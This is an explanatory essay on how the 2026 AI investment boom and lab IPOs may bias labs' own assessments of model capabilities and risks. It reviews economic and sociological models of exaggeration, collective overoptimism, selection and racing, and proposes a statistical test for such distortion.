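# How investment booms affect AI labs' assessments of their own capabilities and risks

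## What labs assess, and what an investment boom is

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each lab assesses what its current and future systems can do and how much harm they could cause. Governments and customers rely on these assessments because few outsiders can run the same tests on the same models. Investors rely on them too, and in 2026 two companies that own AI labs held the two largest initial public offerings in history. Needing investors' money could bias a lab towards overrating what its current or future systems can do. It may also lead the lab to pay less attention to risk, for instance by cutting short pre-release tests or reading an ambiguous result as reassuring.

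The two biases sometimes conflict. A model that finds security flaws faster than any human tester is both commercially valuable and dangerous, so a lab that exaggerates the model's abilities to impress investors also makes it sound more dangerous. But when the lab wants to release the model, it has a reason to conclude that the danger is modest.

### Present ability, forecasts and risk

A capability assessment is a judgement of what an AI system can do now, or of what future systems will do by a given date. To judge present ability, a lab gives a model tasks and scores the results. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the tests, so others may discover a false score within weeks. Nobody can check a forecast until its date arrives, and by then the lab may have spent the money it raised based on that forecast.

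Risk judgements combine an estimate of dangerous ability with a guess at how well safeguards will work and how many people will try to get round them. Several labs have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold a model back. Much then depends on whether the evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold, which the lab itself usually decides. Later events seldom show that a decision was careless, because a model can be risky for a year without doing great harm.

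Labs make each kind of assessment both publicly and internally. A lab publishes test scores in a launch post, while its managers may survey their own staff on how much the model speeds up their work. Its chief executive gives forecasts in interviews, while the finance department makes them in a spreadsheet. It publishes a safety report after a release review that outsiders do not see. The public document with the most legal weight is the prospectus, or Form S-1, which a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public.

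Comparing a lab's public assessment with its internal one helps distinguish deliberate overstatement from sincere overoptimism. Deliberate overstatement means claiming something more favourable than one believes, for gain, so the public assessment is more favourable than the internal one. Both assessments are too favourable when the lab is sincerely overoptimistic, often because the belief is rewarding.

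Internal assessments rarely reach the public, but part of one did in December 2026. *OpenAI unveils fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (The News International, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. A revenue outlook probably contains a capability assessment, since sales depend partly on what the models can do. The shortfall suggests that OpenAI's expectations were high in private as well as in public. This is weak evidence, because a rival may have taken the customers, or managers may have set the target high on purpose.

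### Sentiment, boom, bubble and hype cycle

An investment boom is a period of fast-rising funding and valuations, whether or not later events justify them. A bubble is a boom in which prices rise well above what the assets turn out to be worth. An observer can therefore recognise a boom while it is happening, but calling it a bubble at that stage is a forecast. Economists use "investor sentiment" to mean optimism or pessimism among investors beyond what the available evidence about future profits justifies. Sentiment is harder to establish than a boom or a bubble, because one has to work out what a sensible investor would have expected at the time, and even a sensible investor can lose money.

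Writers on technology often use another term, the hype cycle, which comes from the research and advisory firm Gartner. It describes a curve of expectations over time. A breakthrough attracts publicity, and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". Early products disappoint, and expectations drop into a "trough of disillusionment". They then recover more slowly as users learn what the technology is good for, and level off once it is in productive use. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) applies the curve to the present boom. Stringham, a consultant who helps mid-sized companies adopt AI, thinks investors are wrong to place AI at a single point on it. In his view, much of the hype has moved from chat assistants to agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. He compares asking whether AI is overvalued to asking the same about the internet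 in 1996, when parts of it were wildly overvalued and other parts undervalued.

The usual objection to the curve is that it describes a pattern without explaining or reliably predicting it. It does not explain why expectations overshoot. Neither axis has units, and no rule gives the length of a trough or identifies the technologies that never leave one. A peak is visible only after the fall. Until then, a rising line is as consistent with a crash next month as with ten more years of growth. Stringham's refinement makes the curve more believable but also harder to refute, since almost any news about AI will fit some tool at some stage. The recent debate does not fit the curve neatly either. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* divides the past three years into suspicion, mania and reckoning, so doubt came before enthusiasm as well as after it. The curve is also hard to use for judging labs because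 "expectations" combines investors' hopes, sellers' claims and engineers' private judgement, which may well differ.

### The boom in figures

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, merged with his AI lab xAI and then went public in June 2026. It raised $75 billion at $135 a share, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026), more than double what the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019. The price valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion, and investors ordered more than four times the shares on sale, according to the Free Press Journal. Rockets and satellites account for some of that valuation, so it overstates how much investors bet on xAI. Ruwitch (2026) still counted the sale as the first of three very large AI listings expected that year, in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*.

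Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a record IPO on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. That figure is firmer than the company's market value, on which outlets disagree. CBS News put the value above $2 trillion at the day's high of $114.99 a share. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put it at $1.3 trillion at the close, when the share price was about $97. The fall of about 16% in the share price does not explain the gap, so the two outlets presumably counted different numbers of shares. Before the listing, a private round of $65 billion had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to *OpenAI makes move to go public one week after rival Anthropic*.

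OpenAI has not yet gone public. On 8 June it announced that it had filed a confidential S-1, a draft that the regulator reviews before the public sees it. The company was then valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. OpenAI said it had not settled on a date for going public and that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. By November it was planning to list in 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. OpenAI has kept publishing assessments of its own models throughout that time.

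Prices rose unevenly. On 5 June the Nasdaq index fell 4.2% and the Philadelphia index of chip makers fell 10.3%, its worst day in more than six years. Axios traced part of the fall to Broadcom, a chip company that reported very rapid growth from AI but did not raise its longer-term forecast. SpaceX held its record sale six days later.

Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers showed a broader cooling in November. The bank polled 169 investors with $461 billion under management. Their "net overweight" in technology is the share of managers holding more technology stock than usual minus the share holding less (东方财富网, *美银全球基金经理调查*, 2026). It fell from 37% to 12%, which *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) described as the largest drop in a month since June 2006. A record 38% of those polled thought that companies were overinvesting, and 52% expected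 one of the large data-centre operators to announce a spending cut within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to spend more, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). Yet the managers as a group still held more technology stock than usual, and bets on chip makers remained the most crowded trade.

Anthropic's record sale came a week after the polling ended, on a day when the main US indexes stood at seven-month lows. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported that AI shares were recovering by 1 December. On 4 December they fell again. The chip maker Nvidia was down 8.1% in afternoon trading, and the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) linked the wider worry to doubts that AI can earn enough to repay the investment in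 it. Anthropic's shares had just gained 8.3% to close at a record, according to *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) in the business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Funding conditions can thus differ between a lab and its sector, so a study of their effects has to specify which it measures.

### Are the valuations too high or too low?

One view is that valuations rest on inflated forecasts of capability. *Understanding the LLM Bubble*, a long essay in the policy journal *American Affairs*, takes this view, using figures up to late 2025. It argues that investors could recover their money only if large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reached superintelligence by about 2028. It quotes forecasts that encouraged investors to expect this, such as the claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would surpass human capabilities by 2026 or 2027. It also examines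 OpenAI's financial projections of mid-2025, in which revenue reached $200 billion by 2030 and the profit margin rose from minus 47% in 2028 to plus 19% in 2030. OpenAI had not published the assumptions behind that rise, but the essay conjectures that they included the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning software that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If so, the company's financial projections depended on a capability forecast. The essay also alleges deliberate overstatement, arguing that investors engineered the boom to make vast sums when the companies listed on the stock market.

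The financial argument still has force, but the technical one has not held up well. The essay held that LLMs were by design only pattern matchers, able to automate only low-value work. Agents that write software have since made that claim outdated, and the research group METR has measured a rapid rise in the length of tasks that models can complete. The essay also asked why users who paid $4 billion in 2024 would soon pay hundreds of billions. They do not yet pay that much, but by November 2026 OpenAI alone had annualized revenue of $50 billion.

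The opposite view is that investors still undervalue AI. If AI systems come to do a large part of the world's paid work, a company that captured even a few per cent of the wages would have more revenue than any company has today, and a valuation of one or two trillion dollars could prove too low. Most professional investors do not seem to expect this. In John's account of the November survey, just 3% of fund managers predicted a recession, and they were divided over whether American or international shares would do best in 2027. Those answers would fit an ordinary year, although 2027 is the later of the two dates in Amodei's forecast. The weakness of this view is that even very capable AI may not earn its developers much profit, since competition may pass most of the gain to customers.

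Both views use share prices to judge capability, which they measure poorly. The consultancy Bain surveyed 951 large companies and found that savings from AI were well below projections. Axios quotes the conclusion, "The technology worked. The value didn't arrive." Uber capped its employees' use of AI after spending a year's budget for one coding tool in four months. A lab's shares could fall by half because customers think its products cost too much, even if every published test score is correct.

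### A test for distortion

Investors also put money into AI because the technology improves, which makes the effect of money on judgement hard to isolate. If models get much better in a year, investors will pay more for shares and researchers will bring their forecasts forward, though neither change caused the other. Something like this happened in 2025 and 2026, when progress was fast and sales followed. Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, against $4.6 billion in all of 2025, as Stan reports from its prospectus. Money can also make an optimistic forecast come true, because it buys the chips on which a lab trains its next model, so a lab that makes its forecast more optimistic after raising funds may be reasoning correctly.

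Optimism during a boom is therefore no proof of distortion, which here means an error in an assessment that funding conditions predict and the evidence available at the time does not explain. The definition supplies the test. Take an assessment *A* and the value *Y* that later events or an impartial measurement establish. The error is *e* = *A* − *Y*. Let *F* stand for funding conditions when the lab made the assessment and *I* for the evidence then available. Over many assessments, one estimates

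*e* = *a* + *bF* + *cI* + *u*

where *a* is the average bias that remains when *F* and *I* are zero, and *u* is luck. Distortion shows up in *b*. If capability estimates run too high when money is plentiful, *b* is above zero; if estimates of risk run too low, it is below zero. The term *cI* is there because people misread evidence for many reasons unrelated to money, and leaving it out would load those mistakes onto *b*.

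In a hypothetical case, two labs see the same test results in the same month. The first is about to sell shares and forecasts that AI will master a certain task within 12 months. The second doesn't need money and forecasts 18. If mastery takes 18 months, the first lab's forecast was six months too early. A single pair proves little, because the first lab may have more confident founders, but the same difference across dozens of pairs would be hard to attribute to chance. If mastery takes 12 months, the first lab was right and the second was too cautious.

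In practice there is little data. All the labs are in the same boom, so a hundred forecasts from 2026 are far from a hundred separate trials, and much of the useful comparison has to come from other industries and earlier decades. The evidence *I* may also be biased, since a lab chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. Independent evaluation, in which a body other than the developer tests the model, partly corrects this. Risk judgements often have no *Y*, and the next best check is whether a lab applied its thresholds as written and whether it spent less time on testing as its funding grew.

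A clear result does not identify the cause either. Investors may give most of their money to the labs that were the most optimistic to begin with. This selection effect would push *b* above zero even if nobody at any lab had changed their mind. Ruling it out requires following the same people from before a funding round to after it.

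## Theory: how money could bend a judgement

If labs' errors track their funding, the cause could be deliberate overstatement, sincere overoptimism or selection by investors. Economists and statisticians have modelled all three, mostly without AI in mind, and the models make different predictions about what a lab's private records would show.

### Deliberate overstatement

Professional investors expect companies to exaggerate, but a lab may still gain by inflating its claims, even if investors knock a fifth off every one. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that such discounting doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to exaggerate.

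His model concerns company earnings, which have a lasting part that drifts over time and a temporary part that is luck. Nobody can see the two separately, not even the managers. Managers can add an amount *b* to this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for instance by spending less on looking after customers. Doing so costs the company *c*(*b*) next year, which is always more than it gained. Investors see the total but not the borrowing. They value the shares by forecasting future earnings, and they put a weight *α* on the latest figure. Managers sell a fraction *π* of their shares at the market price and keep the rest. They go on borrowing until the cost next year of one more dollar today reaches

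*c′*(*b*) = [(1 + *r*) / (1 − *π*)] × [1 + *πα* / *r*]

where *r* is the discount rate. Managers who sell no shares stop at 1 + *r*, which is best for the company. Suppose *r* is 10% and *α* is 0.5. A manager who sells 10% of her shares will then give up as much as $1.83 next year for an extra dollar now, and one who sells 30% will give up $3.93.

Investors in the model guess *b* correctly and subtract it, so they are not fooled. Managers still can't stop, because investors would subtract the same amount from an honest company's earnings and conclude that it was weaker than it is. Stein compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by not holding back.

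The same logic could apply to an AI lab's test results. A lab can tune a model to a well-known test, or try many settings and publish the best score. If investors assume that every lab does this, a lab that refuses will look worse than it is. Published scores could then be too high without misleading investors, but they may well mislead customers and officials who don't know how much to subtract. In Stein's model, managers cut spending that outsiders can't see, such as customer care, but mostly spare a new factory because it shows up in the accounts. Safety testing could be cut for the same reason as customer care, since it costs money now and outsiders can hardly tell how thorough it was.

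The pressure grows when a company has little cash and must sell new shares, which raises *π*. It shrinks when current results are a poor guide to the future, which lowers *α*. Stein's example is the biotechnology start-up, whose value depends on a product it has yet to develop. A money manager told him that analysts of such firms joke that they don't worry about current earnings "until they turn positive". AI labs have also attracted investors while losing money, but that probably shifts the pressure to other measures. Investors who can't learn much from profits will look at test scores, demonstrations and sales growth, which gives a lab a reason to inflate them.

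Some companies have more reason to exaggerate than others. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) models companies whose value has just fallen. In the model, managers who know that the trouble is temporary cut investment to raise earnings and so prove their strength, but the strongest companies don't need to. By analogy, labs whose strength is in doubt would exaggerate most, while a lab with an obvious lead would have little need to.

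### Sincere overoptimism

An organisation can also hold a false belief without anybody lying. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models a group whose members work on a shared project and all receive the same news about it. They enjoy looking forward to success and dread failure, and *s* measures how much these feelings matter to them. When bad news arrives, each member can accept it and stop work, or put it out of mind and carry on.

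Denial spreads through a group when one member's denial makes the others worse off, a principle Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion". If carrying on with a failing project adds to the loss, colleagues' denial makes the truth more frightening and more tempting to avoid. But in projects where extra effort helps everyone even when the outlook is poor, as in a sports team, colleagues' overoptimism softens the bad news and makes it easier to face.

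This example applies his equations to invented numbers. Effort yields 1 if the project is sound and −1 if it is flawed, and it costs 0.1. Everyone starts out 90% confident that the project is sound. A fifth of each member's return depends on her own effort and four fifths on her colleagues' effort, and *s* is 0.25. Then everyone learns that the project is flawed. If her colleagues accept this, accepting it too is worth 0 to her and ignoring it is worth −0.05. If they ignore it, accepting it is worth −1.0 to her and ignoring it is worth −0.9. Each member therefore does best by doing what her colleagues do, so the same people with the same evidence can settle into either realism or denial. A person working alone would accept that the project is flawed unless *s* were above 1.1, more than four times its value in this example.

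In Bénabou's model, a boom favours denial because it makes success more valuable and seemingly more likely, and it can leave staff with more of their wealth in the company. He concludes that enterprises are most prone to collective delusion when their technology is new and complex, when they could be profitable but carry a small chance of disaster, and when their members cannot easily leave. That fairly describes an AI lab whose staff own shares they can't yet sell. A chief executive's optimism also matters more than an engineer's, because beliefs spread mainly from managers to staff. Staff have a lot to lose if their managers misjudge the future, while managers lose little if staff work too hard.

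The best evidence that Bénabou cites for sincere belief comes from the American housing bubble. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak. They were also slower to sell as prices fell. People who were only deceiving others would not have risked their own money. The evidence about whole organisations is weaker because it consists largely of case studies of disasters, such as Enron and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and anyone who starts from a disaster will find ignored warnings. The model is also hard to refute with evidence from a single lab, because it allows both realism and denial under the same conditions.

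A stock-market listing could reduce bias in a lab's private judgement while increasing it in the lab's public claims. Once staff can sell their shares, their wealth depends less on the company, so they have less reason to avoid bad news. But managers who are about to sell have more reason to inflate results.

### Telling delusion from deception

Researchers who study large construction projects have long had to separate honest error from deliberate misstatement. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) reports that 44 urban rail projects cost 45% more than planned on average and carried half the passengers forecast. The paper uses "delusion" for the honest errors planners make when they focus on their own project and ignore how similar ones turned out, and "deception" for cases where promoters deliberately understate costs and overstate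 benefits to win approval.

They expect delusion where forecasters seldom learn that they were wrong, and deception where forecasters gain from being wrong. Weather forecasters get prompt feedback and have no reason to lie, so their forecasts are good. Entrepreneurs who own nearly all of their business mainly fool themselves. A third think they are certain to succeed, though more than 80% of such ventures fail. Computer game makers release titles often enough to learn how long the work takes, but they keep announcing dates they will miss because an early date discourages customers from buying a rival's game. Planners of one-off concert halls and stadiums have little chance to learn and much to gain from a low estimate, and their errors are the largest.

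The comparison of railways with roads comes closest to isolating the effect of money. Rail promoters usually compete with one another for a limited national budget, whereas road agencies tend to receive a block of money to divide themselves. Average cost overruns are twice as large for rail. Rail passenger forecasts are about double the actual numbers, while road forecasts show no such bias. In a study of 234 projects, deliberately slanted forecasts were a stated main cause of error in 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Competition for funds probably explains part of the difference between rail and road, but it can't explain all of it, because governments build roads more often and so have more chances to learn.

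Under this scheme, a lab's test scores resemble the release dates of computer games. Feedback is quick, so a persistent error would point to deception. Forecasts of what AI will do in ten years and judgements of rare, severe risks are more like the concert hall, where both deception and honest error could play a part. Flyvbjerg (2013) found in *Survival of the Un-fittest* that planners of large projects systematically underestimate risks as well as costs.

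Some statements fall between delusion and deception. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines words such as "reasoning" and "hallucination", which have a narrow technical sense and a much richer everyday one. An early paper on prompting models to write out intermediate steps left open whether the network was "actually" reasoning, but its title said that the method elicits reasoning. A company can benefit from the everyday sense and, if challenged, say it meant the technical one. LaCroix and colleagues argue that this can happen without an intention to deceive, since funders and the press reward the more exciting word. Such wording overstates a model's abilities only if the everyday sense doesn't apply to the model, and that may change as models improve.

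### Selection

Funding can also go to overrated work when every judge is honest and unbiased. Suppose investors compare 20 projects whose true merit averages zero with a standard deviation of 1, and their ratings add random error with the same standard deviation. On average, the top-rated project scores about 2.64 but has a true merit of about 1.32, because a project is more likely to come top if the error raised its rating.

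The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Ratings combine merit and error, so their standard deviation is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, and multiplying the two figures gives the score of 2.64. Merit accounts for half of the variance in the ratings, so half of the winner's lead comes from merit.

Now let the evidence get weaker, so that the error has a standard deviation of 2. The top project scores about 4.18 and is worth only about 0.84, because merit now accounts for just a fifth of the variance. The overstatement has grown from 1.32 to 3.34, and investors have ended up with a worse project, though nobody has lied or even been hopeful. In general,

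overstatement = *mτ*² / √(*σ*² + *τ*²)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of true merit, *τ* that of the error, and *m* is 1.87 for 20 candidates.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, revised their original simulations but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. The disappointment grows with the number of options. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explainer, it averages about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options and around 2 with 30.

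A boom could worsen selection on both counts, since more founders seek money and investors back ideas at an earlier stage, when there is less evidence. The evidence is weakest for promises about the distant future. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for visions of a transformed civilisation that nobody can check now because they have no fixed date. The paper is a theoretical reading of statements by industry leaders and does not show that their forecasts are wrong. But if investors choose among such visions, the formula implies that the ones they pick will be heavily overrated.

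Investors can correct for selection by shrinking each rating towards the average, by a half in the first example and by four fifths in the second. Companies that run many experiments do something similar, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one such method at Meta, the owner of Facebook. The correction works only if investors know roughly how noisy the ratings are. To allow for hidden choices, they also need to know how many candidates there were, but an outsider who sees one impressive result from a lab seldom knows how many attempts it took.

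Selection can combine with deception. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that when builders can renegotiate after winning a contract, the winner is typically the bidder who most underestimated the cost.

### Promises that others build on

These models treat each claim as a separate event, but a lab that has made a bold forecast may struggle to withdraw it. Sociologists of expectations study what happens after people make promises about a technology. In *Hope Against Hype*, Brown (2003) argues that innovators nearly always have to exaggerate at the start to attract money and allies. Investors, customers and regulators then make plans that rely on the promise, which binds the innovators to it. Drawing on Harro van Lente, Brown adds that supporters need to repeat the promise more firmly as doubts grow, until they can no longer sustain it and it collapses.

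His main case is xenotransplantation, or transplanting animal organs into people. One member of the British body that oversaw the field recalled a prominent scientist who talked as if clinical trials were a week away. The member thought the drug company Novartis had believed this. Novartis later withdrew its funding from the British company Imutran almost overnight, just as reports of concealed negative findings leaked. An AI lab whose forecasts support loans and contracts for data centres could be in a similar position. If so, it would revise its public forecasts later than its private ones, and would do so all at once.

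People close to the research may see trouble earlier. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that people's expectations vary with how closely they are involved in producing the knowledge. Transplants from animals seemed "just around the corner" to policymakers far from the laboratory. This suggests that an AI lab's researchers should be more doubtful than its executives or investors. Bénabou's model suggests the reverse, as does the evidence from housing, where insiders were more deluded than outsiders. Lab staff have better information and a larger stake than most outsiders, so theory alone can't settle which effect is stronger.

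### Racing and safety

A lab may also take less care over a risk that it judges correctly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The "enmity" *e* measures how much a team minds losing.

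Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, every team takes full precautions. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, each team in a race of two chooses a safety level of 0.5. Each team in a race of five chooses 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity *e* among the five teams raises safety to 0.4.

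More information about capabilities makes disaster more likely. When each team knows only its own capability, the most capable team always wins and the weaker ones cut safety most, so the danger comes from races in which even the winner is weak. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team still wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so it cuts corners when a rival is close behind. For two teams with *μ* and *e* equal to 1, the chance of disaster rises from a half with no information to two thirds in either case. Published test scores could therefore make a race more dangerous even if they are accurate.

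The model doesn't include money, and a boom could make the race more or less dangerous. Investors may make it more dangerous by funding more teams, or by rewarding only the winner, which raises the enmity between teams. But if money buys computing power, and computing power matters much more than the time saved by skipping precautions, then *μ* rises and teams become safer. The model also assumes a single race with a single winner, whereas real labs release one system after another and could lose customers after an accident. Finally, its teams know exactly what risk they are running, so the model can explain a wrong assessment only with the added assumption that a lab that tests less will also find fewer dangers.

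### What pushes the other way

Reputation restrains exaggeration best when the truth comes out before the next request for money. Analysts' forecast errors become clear each time a company reports its earnings. Feedback was slower for Eurotunnel, the company behind the Channel Tunnel. In 1987 it told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but the tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recount that the share price more than tripled in the year and a half before the overruns emerged, then fell by two thirds.

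Repeated fundraising can discourage exaggeration or encourage it. A lab that must return to the same investors next year has a reason not to disappoint them. But Stein points out that managers who know they will need to sell more shares have a reason to inflate results now. In his model, companies can't build a reputation for honesty because investors subtract the same amount from every company's results. In practice, investors could learn which companies to trust, but only from claims they can check within about a year.

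Legal liability discourages specific false statements, but it may also lead companies to express their optimism through forecasts and ambiguous words, which are harder to prove false. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest criminal penalties for the most misleading forecasts. They also want private financiers to provide at least a third of a project's capital without a government guarantee, so that someone with money at stake checks the figures. Investors in AI labs risk their own money, but those who plan to sell soon have less reason to check.

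Protecting dissenters counteracts sincere overoptimism. In Bénabou's model, members of a group gain from setting up such protection before bad news arrives, because they are less tempted to deny news that is likely to resurface. Once the news has arrived, the same members may want to silence whoever brings it.

Labs usually have an incentive to rate their models highly, but capability thresholds reverse it for dangerous abilities by making a high rating expensive, at least where labs apply them strictly. A lab short of funds might overrate its model's skill at programming and underrate its skill at breaking into computers, although the two abilities overlap. General enthusiasm about AI would not produce that pattern, since an enthusiast would overrate both.

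The table sets out what each mechanism predicts if it acts alone.

| Mechanism | Public statements | Internal statements | When the same lab raises money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate overstatement | Ability too high, risk too low | Accurate | Public claims become more favourable; internal ones stay put |
| Sincere overoptimism | Too hopeful | Equally hopeful, with leaders setting the tone | Both become more hopeful as staff have more at stake |
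| Selection | Too high at funded labs, most of all where evidence is weak | Too high to the same degree | Neither changes; the lab was already overrated |
| Commitment to past promises | Slow to reflect bad news, then a sudden fall | Doubts appear earlier, first among researchers | Public forecasts become harder to withdraw |
| Racing | Little mention of reduced precautions | Accurate about the risk, unless less testing hides it | Less care if more rivals get funds; more if computing power decides the race |
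| Costly thresholds | Dangerous abilities rated too low | Accurate if the lab is deceiving others, too low if it is deceiving itself | Ratings fall further if a delay would endanger the sale |

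## Stock-market studies of analysts and managers

Analysts at banks and brokerages forecast the earnings of thousands of companies, and within about a year the companies report the actual figures. This gives researchers a long record of dated judgements with measured outcomes, which AI labs' assessments mostly lack. Researchers can also estimate how excited investors were when an analyst made each forecast. If market mood biases professionals who regularly see their own mistakes, it could also bias people whose forecasts nobody can check for years.

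### Measuring the market's mood

*Investor Sentiment and the Cross‐Section of Stock Returns* (Baker and Wurgler, 2006) introduced the index of investor sentiment that many later studies use. Nobody can observe unjustified optimism directly, so the index combines six market measures that each reflect it imperfectly. The weights in the table come from the monthly version, calculated for 1966 to 2005 in *Investor Sentiment in the Stock Market* (Baker and Wurgler, 2007).

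| Measure | Why it may indicate mood | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Discount on closed-end funds, whose shares can trade below the value of what the funds own | Small investors hold many of these shares, and the discount widens when they are gloomy | −0.23 |
| Share turnover on the New York Stock Exchange | Betting on a fall is costly, so carried-away investors trade more when they are hopeful | +0.23 |
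| Number of initial public offerings (IPOs) | Companies list when investors are eager | +0.24 |
| Average first-day return on IPOs | Enthusiastic buyers bid up new shares | +0.29 |
| Premium on dividend-paying shares | Investors pay more for safety when they are nervous | −0.32 |
| New shares as a proportion of all new shares and debt | Companies prefer to sell shares when prices are high | +0.23 |

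Baker and Wurgler first remove the trend from turnover, which rose for decades after the United States deregulated brokers' commissions in 1975. They regress each measure on growth in industrial production, consumption and employment and on a recession indicator, and keep only the part that these variables don't explain. They then put the six remainders on a common scale and find the weighted sum that captures as much of their joint movement as possible, called the first principal component. In the annual version from an earlier draft, *Investor sentiment and the cross-section of stock returns* (Baker and Wurgler, 2003), this sum accounted for 53% of the variance in the six measures.

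The finished index has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a month when all six measures are one standard deviation from their averages in the optimistic direction, the index is 0.23 + 0.23 + 0.24 + 0.29 + 0.32 + 0.23, or 1.54. If only the two IPO measures are that far from their averages and the other four are at theirs, the index is 0.53.

The index is high in years that histories of the stock market describe as manias, such as 1968 and 1999. More tellingly, it predicts which shares will do badly. Between 1963 and 2001, unprofitable companies' shares returned 0.92 percentage points a month more than those of profitable companies in years that began with low sentiment, and 0.33 points a month less in years that began with high sentiment. Investors had apparently paid too little for unprofitable companies when sentiment was low and too much when it was high. The extra returns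 could instead have been a reward for extra risk, but only if investors regarded the old, profitable companies as the riskier ones for about half the period.

Baker and Wurgler give two reasons why investors' mood affects young and unprofitable companies most. These companies have no record of earnings and very uncertain futures, so investors can defend almost any price for them. Their shares are also costly and risky to bet against, so sceptics are slow to correct the price.

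Researchers disagree about whether the index measures only mood. In *Investor Sentiment Purged*, Tu (2020) argues that the six measures are closely related to economic fundamentals, so studies that treat the index as pure psychology could mislead. Baker and Wurgler had already reported that the index looks almost the same with or without the adjustment for economic conditions. But that adjustment accounts for the general state of the economy, not for news that a particular technology works. If a new AI model impressed investors for good reason, more companies would go public, first-day returns would jump, and the index would count justified enthusiasm as sentiment.

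One figure for the whole market can also miss a boom in part of it. General sentiment was low in the early 1970s, yet investors paid extreme prices for the "Nifty Fifty", a group of large, consistently profitable companies. The index would probably understate the present boom too, so 2026 could look calmer than 1999 even if investors were just as carried away about AI. It counts IPOs without regard to size, so SpaceX and Anthropic would add only two to a monthly count that has at times exceeded 100. Private funding rounds would hardly register, and heavy borrowing to build data centres would lower the share of new finance that comes from selling stock. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, as Stan reported, whereas those of the browser company Netscape rose 108% on theirs, in August 1995.

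Other measures offer a partial check. Lutz's *The Asymmetric Effects of Investor Sentiment* builds an index from the returns on lottery-like shares, which attract individual investors with a small chance of a very large gain. The index moves closely with Baker and Wurgler's, but both depend on market prices and so may share the same flaw. The University of Michigan's survey of consumer confidence avoids that problem because it measures the public's views of the economy. It has no question about share prices, but Baker and Wurgler note that changes in its results correlate highly with changes in a survey of investors.

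### Do analysts share the mood?

Hribar and McInnis (2012), in *Investor Sentiment and Analysts' Earnings Forecast Errors*, compared analysts' forecast errors with investor sentiment. They used more than 646,000 monthly observations from August 1983 to December 2006, according to a University of Iowa press release by Snee, and studied forecasts of both earnings per share and long-term earnings growth. If the error is defined as the forecast minus the earnings the company later reported, a positive error means the analyst was too optimistic.

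Forecasts were too optimistic on average in every month of the period, whether sentiment was low or high. That constant optimism corresponds to *a*, the average bias, in the test for distortion, and is not by itself evidence that sentiment affected forecasts. The evidence for that is that the errors changed with sentiment, and by different amounts at different companies. When sentiment was high, forecasts became relatively more optimistic for companies that were hard to value, meaning those that were small, young, unprofitable or volatile, or that paid no dividends.

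A simple version of the comparison is

error = *a* + *bS* + *cH* + *d*(*S* × *H*) + *u*

where *S* is sentiment, *H* is 1 for a company that is hard to value and 0 for one that is easy, and *u* is luck. The coefficient *b* measures how far high sentiment raises the error at an easy company, *c* is the extra error at a hard one when sentiment is average, and *d* is the extra effect of sentiment on a hard one. Hribar and McInnis's main finding is that *d* is above zero.

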